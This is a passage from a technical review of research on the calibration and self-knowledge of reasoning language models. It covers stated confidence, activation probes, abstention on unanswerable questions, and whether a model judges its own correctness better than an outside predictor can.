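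Asking a model to evaluate its confidence in a second turn, after it had answered, could worsen its calibration. When Zeng and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1, its expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551. The same method lowered Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 0.623 to 0.506.

### More reasoning within the same model

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More effort improved accuracy and calibration on average across the two models and five question sets. Calibration improved where accuracy rose substantially. On GPQA, accuracy increased by 10.8 percentage points between low and high effort, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy increased only slightly and ECE got worse.

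To see how effort affected confidence in errors, the researchers selected questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. This average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from low to high effort. Zhao and colleagues found that o3-mini also gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA at high effort, so it may also have become more likely to attempt an answer.

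Rising confidence in wrong answers means that the model distinguishes right from wrong answers less well only if its confidence in right answers rises less. The matching test would measure confidence on questions that the model got right at every level, but Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors, not AUROC.

They also gave each trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to reassess the answer. When told to look for flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. An instruction to find flaws may lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so the first two models' calibration could have improved without the models getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

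Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious (*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*). For each statistic, the model gave an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level.

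With more reasoning effort, the models gave wider ranges relative to their estimates, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often. This resembles learned hedging, though the comparison is imperfect because the models did not answer the same questions at each effort level. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, gave no usable answer to 88.8% of questions at low effort, mostly because it ran out of tokens. Hobor and colleagues could bring most models close to 95% coverage by stretching all of a model's ranges on a given topic by the same factor. That correction improves calibration but doesn't identify which estimates are least reliable.

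In some other tests, models that reason longer tend to be less confident. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks became more complex, models that reasoned briefly found a smaller share of the solutions but stayed confident, while models that reasoned at length became less confident. This suggests that long reasoning made them more sensitive to difficulty, but this sensitivity would not necessarily help them tell right answers from wrong ones on tasks of similar difficulty.

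### Two studies with weaker evidence

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The scientists who write these reports label their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels and asked models to guess them.

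Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar set of judgements about causes of cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6%. Accuracy did not steadily rise or fall with more reasoning. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

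The task measures knowledge of what experts believe, not confidence in the model's own answers. A model could guess "high confidence" and still assign that guess a low probability of being correct. The results show that reasoning does not always make a model's judgements more cautious, but they provide little evidence about self-knowledge.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, report that calibration is worst with a small amount of reasoning. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, on 47 trick questions involving tasks such as counting and logic. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 when it was told to answer directly, 0.104 when told to write two or three sentences first, 0.050 when told to work step by step, and 0.015 when told to explore several approaches.

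Those ECEs cannot be right if they come from the same responses as the rest of the results. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, and Hiremath and Hiremath report differences far larger than the corresponding ECEs: 0.49 without reasoning and 0.245 with the most reasoning. These differences suggest that overconfidence fell with more reasoning, mainly because the model got more answers right. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence was at least 95% in both cases. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because only 42% of the study's responses were usable.

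The researchers attribute their result to "hypothesis lock-in," in which a longer trace strengthens an early answer, as in the Mylopoulos example. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence for such a process in models that answer questions about images. When these models answered the same question repeatedly with their earlier reasoning still in context, the token probabilities of their answers approached 100% after one round, but accuracy did not improve. Stated confidence may behave differently from token probabilities.

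### Confidence over repeated attempts

If separate attempts at a question reveal more about an answer's reliability than one trace does, the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect all the available information. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, using three reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. They sampled several answers to each question, took the most common one, and measured the average confidence stated for it, the share of attempts that agreed with it, and the average of the two.

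The table gives AUROC for each method.

| Method | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one attempt | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight attempts | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight attempts | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two attempts | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined, eight attempts | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

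Combining a model's stated confidence with the agreement between its answers did better with two attempts than either signal alone did with eight. Suppose a model states 90% confidence both times. The combined score is 0.95 if the answers match and 0.70 if they differ. The score is lower when they differ because the disagreement is a sign of uncertainty not reflected in the stated confidence.

Better answers do not explain this gain. When two attempts disagree, the researchers pick one at random, so average accuracy should be the same as with one attempt. With eight attempts, the vote can also change which answers are right, so the gain in AUROC is harder to interpret. The mathematics average is less certain than the others because it includes a competition set with only 60 problems.

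A long reasoning trace evidently doesn't bring out all the information a model has about its answer, though here an outside program had to compare the model's attempts to get more of it.

Del and colleagues also tried six ways of asking for confidence. In three of them, the model reread the whole trace before rating the answer. In mathematics, AUROC was 0.676 when the instructions told the model to focus on hedging language and 0.738 when they told it to check whether the steps were valid and consistent. Focusing on hedging language also gave the worst results in the other two fields. If doubt in the traces closely followed the model's chance of being wrong, it should have been a more useful guide.

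### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about calibration comes from differences in how hard the questions are. R1-Distill-Qwen got 73% of TriviaQA right, and its average confidence was within about 4 points of that. On SimpleQA it got 7% right, but its average confidence was about 77%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. The two studies asked for confidence in different ways, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a model that states about 75% confidence on most questions will look well calibrated on TriviaQA and far too confident on SimpleQA.

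Mei and colleagues also found that, across their question sets, higher accuracy went with lower ECE in all four models they tested. The correlation was almost perfect in three models but weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.69), which suggests that its confidence changed more with difficulty.

The results for discrimination are more consistent. Reasoning models usually had a higher AUROC than their ordinary counterparts on problems that require working out, and a similar or higher AUROC on factual questions. This supports the self-knowledge explanation, but reasoning also often changed the answers, which can itself affect AUROC. Learned hedging explains the results as well as self-knowledge does when ECE improves but AUROC does not, as with R1-Distill-Qwen's ten-level confidence ratings on TriviaQA.

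GLM-Z1 had a lower AUROC than GLM-4 on both sets of mathematics questions (0.633 against 0.681 on one), while the reasoning models in Zeng and colleagues' study made large gains in mathematics. Yoon and colleagues attribute the drop to the multiple-choice format. If GLM-4 calculated an answer that was not among the options, it picked the nearest one and lowered its confidence from 95% to 85%. The missing answer is a useful clue to an error, but this doesn't explain why GLM-Z1 made less use of it.

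The relation between trace length and confidence is also unclear. Longer traces often come with lower confidence, but this could be because harder questions tend to produce both, and extra effort might still raise confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of −0.36 between length and confidence in one model even after controlling for difficulty. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relation across models.

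It is also unclear why OpenAI's o1 differed from the open models. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and declined more of them. DeepSeek-R1 was also better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart, but it declined far fewer questions. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to show whether its developers rewarded it for declining to answer.

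## Probes of what the model represents internally

Researchers who can read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) do not have to rely on its stated confidence. If reasoning adds self-knowledge in the middle sense, the activations should predict correctness better after reasoning than before, and that information should affect whether the model abstains. Most studies test only one of these predictions.

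### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In Gemma 3 27B there are 62 layers and each list has 5,376 numbers. To build a probe, researchers run a model on questions whose answers they know, save the numbers from one layer at one token, and label each case by whether the model answered correctly. They then fit a small classifier, often this one:

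p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of saved numbers, w assigns a weight to each of them, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. Researchers adjust w and b until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, then test the probe on new questions, usually by computing its AUROC.

A probe's high AUROC shows that the model's activations contain information about whether its answer is correct, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

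### Right and wrong answers within a trace

A long reasoning trace often reaches several answers before the final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the traces of six reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They had another model judge whether the answer in each part was correct, and trained probes on the activations at the end of each part.

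On new problems of the same kind, most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.7. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on competition mathematics, though that test had only 25 problems. The probes' ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 and was mostly below 0.1. Because the probes were trained on the correct labels, their calibration does not show that the models' own confidence is well calibrated.

The researchers also used a probe to decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop reasoning. When they stopped it at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of problems right, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With a cut-off of 90%, it used 19% fewer tokens and accuracy did not change. The model had evidently kept reasoning after its activations indicated a right answer.

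Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model related to R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This probe predicted correctness much less well than the reasoning model's, which they take as a sign that training on long reasoning strengthens the internal signal of correctness. But some of the difference could come from the amount of training data. The ordinary model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's traces supplied 6,259.

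The signal also appeared before the model had finished working out an answer. Probes applied 10%, 50% and 95% of the way through a part of the trace had accuracies of about 65%, 69% and 74%, rising to 79% near the end. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right, so a rule that called every answer right would have scored about as well as the best probe. AUROC, on which such a rule would do no better than chance, also rose towards the end.

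A late rise in a probe's score may come partly from the answer itself, because just before a model writes an answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) trained probes to read which answer a model would give. In one test, the probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in the conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. A probe that appears to detect a decision may therefore only be reading the next word. But with a different model and task, the final answer was the stronger signal.

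### A signal before the answer begins

A model's activations contain some information about whether its answer will be correct before it has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six models at the last token of each question. For each model, they separately averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, then drew a line between the two averages. The position of a new question's activations along this line predicted whether the model would answer it correctly.

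On trivia questions, this probe had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for the models' stated confidence. A predictor that used only the text of the question did better than the probe for five of the six models, but it transferred less well to other topics. On questions about which country a city was in, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for the probe. The activations therefore contained useful information beyond the wording of the question.

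Some models replied "I don't know" even though the instructions urged them to answer. The questions that got this reply lay at the low end of the line, further out than the ones the models answered incorrectly. This result is less striking because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the line, which would have pushed these questions towards the low end. But that doesn't explain why they lay further out than the questions answered incorrectly.

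The signal may largely reflect familiarity. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Familiarity is a sensible basis for confidence, but these people are familiar to nearly every model, so a probe trained on another model's activations might have predicted the same successes.

None of the six models reasoned at length, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model that the researchers prompted like the others. The probe also failed on primary-school mathematics problems, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. A signal present before any reasoning can explain how a model might know which facts it has stored, but evidently not how it might know whether a calculation will succeed.

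### What thinking adds to the early signal

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would succeed at each of three effort settings, again before it had written anything. The table gives their results for mathematics, where they took the most common answer from five attempts as the model's answer.

| Effort | Problems right | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe | AUROC, wording of the question |
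|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

At higher effort, the model solved more problems but the linear probe became less accurate. One explanation is that success after long reasoning depends more on how the reasoning goes, which the model cannot know in advance. The trace would then add more information about whether the model will succeed. However, the non-linear probe recovered much of the lost accuracy at high effort, so the information may have been present beforehand in a form that a linear probe could not detect. On a different task, predicting the share of attempts that would succeed, the non-linear probe did worse than the linear one at every effort level.

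A more direct test compares probes early and late in the same trace. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mainly with ordinary models working through mathematics problems step by step. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.787 after the first step and 0.800 at the end of the trace, so the remaining steps added almost nothing. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, it rose from 0.686 after the first step to 0.852 for the full trace.

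The second comparison is consistent with long reasoning adding information about correctness, but it is weak evidence because scores varied greatly between samples of problems. Qwen2.5-3B's full-trace probe scored 0.800 on one sample of 89 problems and 0.953 on another of 200. If the reasoning model's two scores come from different samples, the choice of problems could explain much of the gain.

The signal hardly showed in the models' stated confidence. On a scale up to 5, they rated their confidence at an average of 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to correct errors by altering the activations, choosing among several traces with the probe, and asking the model to revise answers the probe had flagged. None of these methods reliably improved accuracy. They conclude that the signal can be used to detect errors but doesn't cause anything.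 The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they didn't test whether the signal might lead a model to decline a question even if it can't help repair the calculation.

### Unanswerable questions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied five reasoning models on flawed mathematics problems, such as ones missing a key fact. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. When they failed to do so, they either invented a missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and calculated an answer, or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. On a test set of 284 flawed problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly abstained on 16.9%, gave an invented answer to 27.8% and failed to finish on 55.3%.

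To see whether the models had recognised the flaws, the researchers interrupted the failed traces at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that had run out of tokens, the model could answer "I don't know" when interrupted. This was less common in traces that ended in an invented answer, though it became more common as model size increased.

The researchers could interrupt a long trace at many points, so an occasional "I don't know" could have been luck. They therefore also asked the models why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave the right reason. But asking this reveals that the problem has a flaw, which makes the task much easier.

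The probes don't have this weakness. Liu and colleagues trained them on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems and averaged the probes' predictions over the trace so far. Accuracy at telling the two kinds of problem apart rose steadily during reasoning and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. By then a trace may state that information is missing, as many did in AbstentionBench, so the probe may partly be detecting what the model has already written. In either case, the model often didn't act on information it had.

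The researchers then used the probe while the model was reasoning. When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, a program added a warning that information might be missing and told the model to stop and say "I don't know" if it was. The table shows the effect.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Answerable problems right |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
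| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose sharply on the flawed problems, while accuracy on the sound ones fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. A general increase in caution would have lowered that accuracy more.

When the program ended R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning early without the warning, the model abstained on only 26.1% of the flawed problems, and its rate of invented answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4%. The activations contained enough information to choose when to intervene, but the intervention had to include the warning to be effective.

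### Whether confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between confidence and abstention in four phases. The researchers turned SimpleQA into a test with four options per question. In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four, and the researchers measured confidence from the token probabilities. In the second, the models could choose a fifth option, to abstain.

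GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. The researchers modelled its chance of abstaining on a question as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

Confidence is measured in the first phase, before the model could abstain. Difficulty is measured by the share of 20 other runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o answered correctly. Including difficulty tests whether the model simply abstains on hard questions. Confidence predicted abstention much better than difficulty did, and adding difficulty to a formula that already included confidence improved the prediction little.

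According to the fitted formula, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. It would shift gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, abstaining on about 73% of questions at 57% confidence and about 27% at 97% confidence.

These abstentions were only slightly better than random ones at preventing errors. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Assuming it would otherwise have given the same answers as in the first phase, its abstentions had a d' of about 0.3. On a separate set of questions, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, equivalent to a d' of about 1.8. GPT-4o therefore seems to have used only a small part of the available information. The instructions may have contributed to this, because they wrongly warned that some questions might have no correct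 option.

For the third phase, the researchers needed access to activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred answering only weakly. All 50 answers were correct, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a pattern. They could then add or subtract this pattern while the model processed new questions, a method called activation steering.

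Steering greatly changed how often Gemma abstained. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% with the low-confidence push to 53.7% with the high-confidence one. For comparison, in the worked example with d' at 1, declining two-thirds of the questions raised accuracy from 50% to 76%. Steering mostly changed how willing Gemma was to answer, and the model remained poor at choosing which questions to answer.

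Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the other options, and 26% to a change in how the model used its confidence. This breakdown is partly circular because the measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and a model that picks its most probable option abstains whenever that probability is highest. The steering pattern also came from comparing cases where the model answered with cases where it abstained, so it may partly represent a willingness to answer rather than a judgement about the answer.

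In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models how confident they had to be to answer, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the required level rose, and its confidence from the first phase still helped predict which questions it declined, as expected of a model that compares its confidence with a threshold. But it was more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a required level of only 46%.

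Gemma's activations just before it answered only weakly predicted whether the answer would be correct (AUROC 0.59). Their information about correctness did not improve predictions of abstention once the researchers controlled for the model's token probabilities and stated confidence. The study gives good evidence that something like confidence drives abstention, but this confidence can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

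### A signal just after the answer

A model may be better at judging an answer after writing it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it answered again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

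The researchers placed a probe at the line break directly after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations there can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check the answer. The probe still predicted which wrong answers the model would later reject, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the analysis. The best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities reached 0.715.

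The researchers ran several controls to check whether the probe was picking up some simpler feature. A probe on an early token of the question predicted nothing useful, which rules out a signal available at every position. They also trained a separate probe to estimate whether the model generally knew the answer to a question. Its direction in the activations was almost unrelated to the error signal, so the error signal was not just a measure of how hard the question was.

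The activations after the answer also weakly predicted which errors the model could correct. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance. This small advantage held in a second model and on a second task.

To test whether the model used the signal, the researchers scrambled the answer as the model read it back, which reduced the d' of its error detection from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the line break raised d' to 0.89, but restoring them at some later positions had no effect, even though probes could decode the model's verdict there too.

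Replacing the line break's activations with average values had no effect unless the researchers also disrupted the last token of the answer, which appears to carry the same signal.

Neither causal study used long reasoning, but the second suggests how reasoning could help. If part of the error signal appears only after a model has written an answer, a model that answers at once cannot use it to decide whether to answer. A reasoning model can write a candidate answer in its trace and act on the signal before giving its final response. The researchers propose that reasoning models backtrack for this reason, but they did not test it. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues studied long traces, but they read activations without changing them, so their results can't show whether the signal affects abstention.

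### Difficulty as a hidden cue

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses a formula to show how differences in difficulty between problems can raise a probe's AUROC:

AUROC = λ × AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different problems)

Here λ is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which both answers are to the same problem. A measure of problem difficulty gives both answers in such a pair the same score, so its AUROC on these pairs is exactly 0.5. If λ is 0.05 and the measure reaches 0.9 on pairs from different problems, its overall AUROC is 0.88. With only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a perfect AUROC cannot show that the probe has learned anything about the particular attempt.

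On 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that did not use the traces had an AUROC of 0.873, as high as many published probes. Bulut also closely reconstructed a probe that reads the first few tokens of a trace. After four tokens, it scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. Its early signal therefore came from information about the problem rather than about how the attempt would turn out.

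These results concern the beginning of a trace, and Bulut acknowledges that activations at intermediate answers may contain more information. Yuan and colleagues compared full right and wrong traces for the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe detected more than problem difficulty. In the reasoning model they tested, wrong traces did not score higher than right ones, but only 14 problems had both kinds of trace, too few for a firm conclusion.

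Probes can also depend on the subject they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues' probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.82 when trained and tested on primary-school mathematics, but only 0.56 when tested on logic puzzles. A probe trained on logic puzzles transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.77 on the mathematics. If the model had one general signal of correctness, a probe for it should transfer more evenly.

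### Finding where the reasoning fails

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, October 2026) tests probes on long traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The main probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The activations added some information, but the gain was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile.

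They also tried to find the step at which a trace went wrong. They had the model continue several times from many points in each trace and counted how often it reached the right answer. If it could still succeed before a certain step but almost never afterwards, they marked that step as the point of failure. They trained a probe to find this step in Qwen3-4B, but in ten runs it never did better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace alone. The activations may still contain the location, because they estimated the true step from only a few continuations and sometimes recorded activations slightly too early in the trace.

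The wrong answers that the probe misses matter more for abstention. When one bad step had ruined a trace from Qwen3-8B, the probe rated the wrong answer as at least 50% likely to be right in 81% of cases. It missed nearly the same share of wrong answers on problems that the model almost never solved from the start. When the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested, the probe missed only 47%. A system that abstained whenever the probe's estimate fell below 50% would let through about four in five wrong answers to problems beyond the model's ability, where abstaining matters most.

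## Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A model that abstains well may only be recognising hard questions, which another model could also do. To test for self-knowledge in the strong sense, researchers build one predictor on the model and another on a different model, and train both on the same record of which questions the first model got right. If the first model has private information, the predictor built on it should do better on new questions.

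*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, taken from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The model must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. A reasoning model that uses thousands of tokens on a question should therefore be compared with an outsider that may use as many.

### Predicting one's own success and another model's

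In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) compared how well models from five families predict their own success with how well other models predict it, using MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. In the main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 questions to predict their own success and each other's, then tested them on 3,500. The table gives AUROC for predictors that saw only the question and for those that also saw the answer.

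| Model predicted | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen gets more MMLU questions right, so it could identify wrong answers more often. Llama probably had particular trouble detecting its own errors, since a model that gives a wrong answer will tend to judge that answer correct.

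Hiding the answer removed most of this advantage, and neither model was clearly the best judge of itself without it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness, but the accuracy figures they emphasise are poor evidence for this. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have done as well.

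The AUROCs are consistent with a small private signal. Averaging over both models cancels out differences in their general ability, and the average AUROC is 0.013 higher for self-prediction. The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 in two pairs of smaller models. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, though all three favor self-prediction.

A general predictor can also work on a model whose records it was not trained on. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and tested it on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model outside that group. The trained Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own judgement of whether its answers were right. The comparison gives Qwen3-8B an advantage, because Qwen3-32B had no special training in judging its answers.

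### Questions on which models disagree

Models tend to get the same questions right, which can hide a model's private information about what it knows. Suppose Llama and Gemma each have an internal sign that they know a fact. Because the two usually succeed or fail together, a predictor built on Gemma can use Gemma's sign to forecast whether Llama will answer correctly. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

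They trained probes on the activations of three ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, recorded at the end of each question. They call a model's advantage over outsiders the premium gap:

premium gap = AUROC(own probe) − AUROC(best outside probe)

Both probes predict the same model's success. Across all questions, Llama and Qwen had almost no premium gap. Gemma had a gap of about 0.02 on factual questions, but its activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' success. Gemma's activations may therefore just contain more information about questions in general.

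Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If they had retrained the probes on these questions, an outside probe could have learned to predict its own model's result and reverse it, because one model is right whenever the other is wrong.

On these questions, a model's own probe beat the outside probes in all nine combinations of three models and three factual question sets, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

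The factual advantage is small. The paper puts it at about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. The percentage is the share of the possible improvement that a model's own probe achieved:

(own − outside) / (1 − outside)

In a version of the test that added Qwen3-32B as another outside predictor, the premium gap for the three models, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034. This means the model's own probe ranked about two or three more pairs correctly out of every 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The gaps were 0.03 to 0.08 in a second set of figures, apparently for the best layer.

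Even the better probe, the model's own, did poorly on these questions. The reported percentages imply that its average AUROC was only about 0.50 to 0.57, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. The restriction to disagreements may also exaggerate the gap by making the outside probe worse, since an outside probe that uses its own model's success as a clue will be misled whenever the two models differ.

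The advantage first appears between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the layers and then grows, as expected if it arises when the model retrieves a fact. But much of what the probes detected was familiarity with the subject. When the researchers gave the models only the names and nouns from factual questions, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance.

The probes used activations from before the model had calculated anything, so the lack of an advantage in mathematics doesn't mean that a model can't judge its own calculations.

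Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether what models say about themselves contains private information. They asked 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, whether they could answer various questions, and compared the replies with the models' results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were harder but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it. After the researchers allowed for how often each model was right overall, knowing that one model had said yes and another no gave almost no information about which would do better.

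Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only when a reasoning model was paired with an ordinary one. The reasoning models had tried to solve the problem in their traces before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting discount this result because they wanted to measure what a model knows about its abilities without using them. But according to the self-knowledge explanation, reasoning helps by letting the model try the problem. It is unclear whether an outsider that tried the same problem would have learned as much.

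### Right and wrong attempts at the same question

Comparing attempts at the same question also rules out difficulty as a cue, as in Bulut's study of probes. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. One of its measures of certainty was how much more likely the top-ranked next token was than the twentieth, averaged over the response. The AUROC for telling right responses from wrong ones was 0.801 when the responses were to different questions and 0.583 when they were to the same question. The pooled AUROC, which counts both kinds of pair, was 0.799, close to the first figure because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

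A pooled AUROC therefore barely reflects how well a model can judge its own attempts. Even if the measure had ranked every same-question pair correctly, the pooled figure would have risen only to about 0.803. GLM-Z1's AUROC on trivia questions was 0.102 higher than its ordinary counterpart's, but this might be only because it was better at recognising obscure questions, which an outsider might do equally well.

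However, some differences between questions are private to the model. Whether a model has stored a particular birthday, for example, is a fact about that model that stays the same across its attempts at the question. A test that compares attempts at the same question would miss this kind of self-knowledge, but Ashuach and colleagues' test on disagreements could detect it.

The contrast in Zhou and colleagues' results also depends partly on which questions they included. A model got some questions right every time and others wrong every time, and those are easy to tell apart. On a related measure, certainty scored 0.740 at ranking questions by difficulty and 0.615 at ranking attempts at the same question. When the researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, the first score fell to 0.666, and the remaining difference between the two scores could be due to chance.

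Early in a response, certainty barely helped distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. It became more informative towards the end, and certainty about the tokens of the final answer had an average AUROC of 0.633. So some information about whether an attempt has succeeded seems to emerge as the model works.

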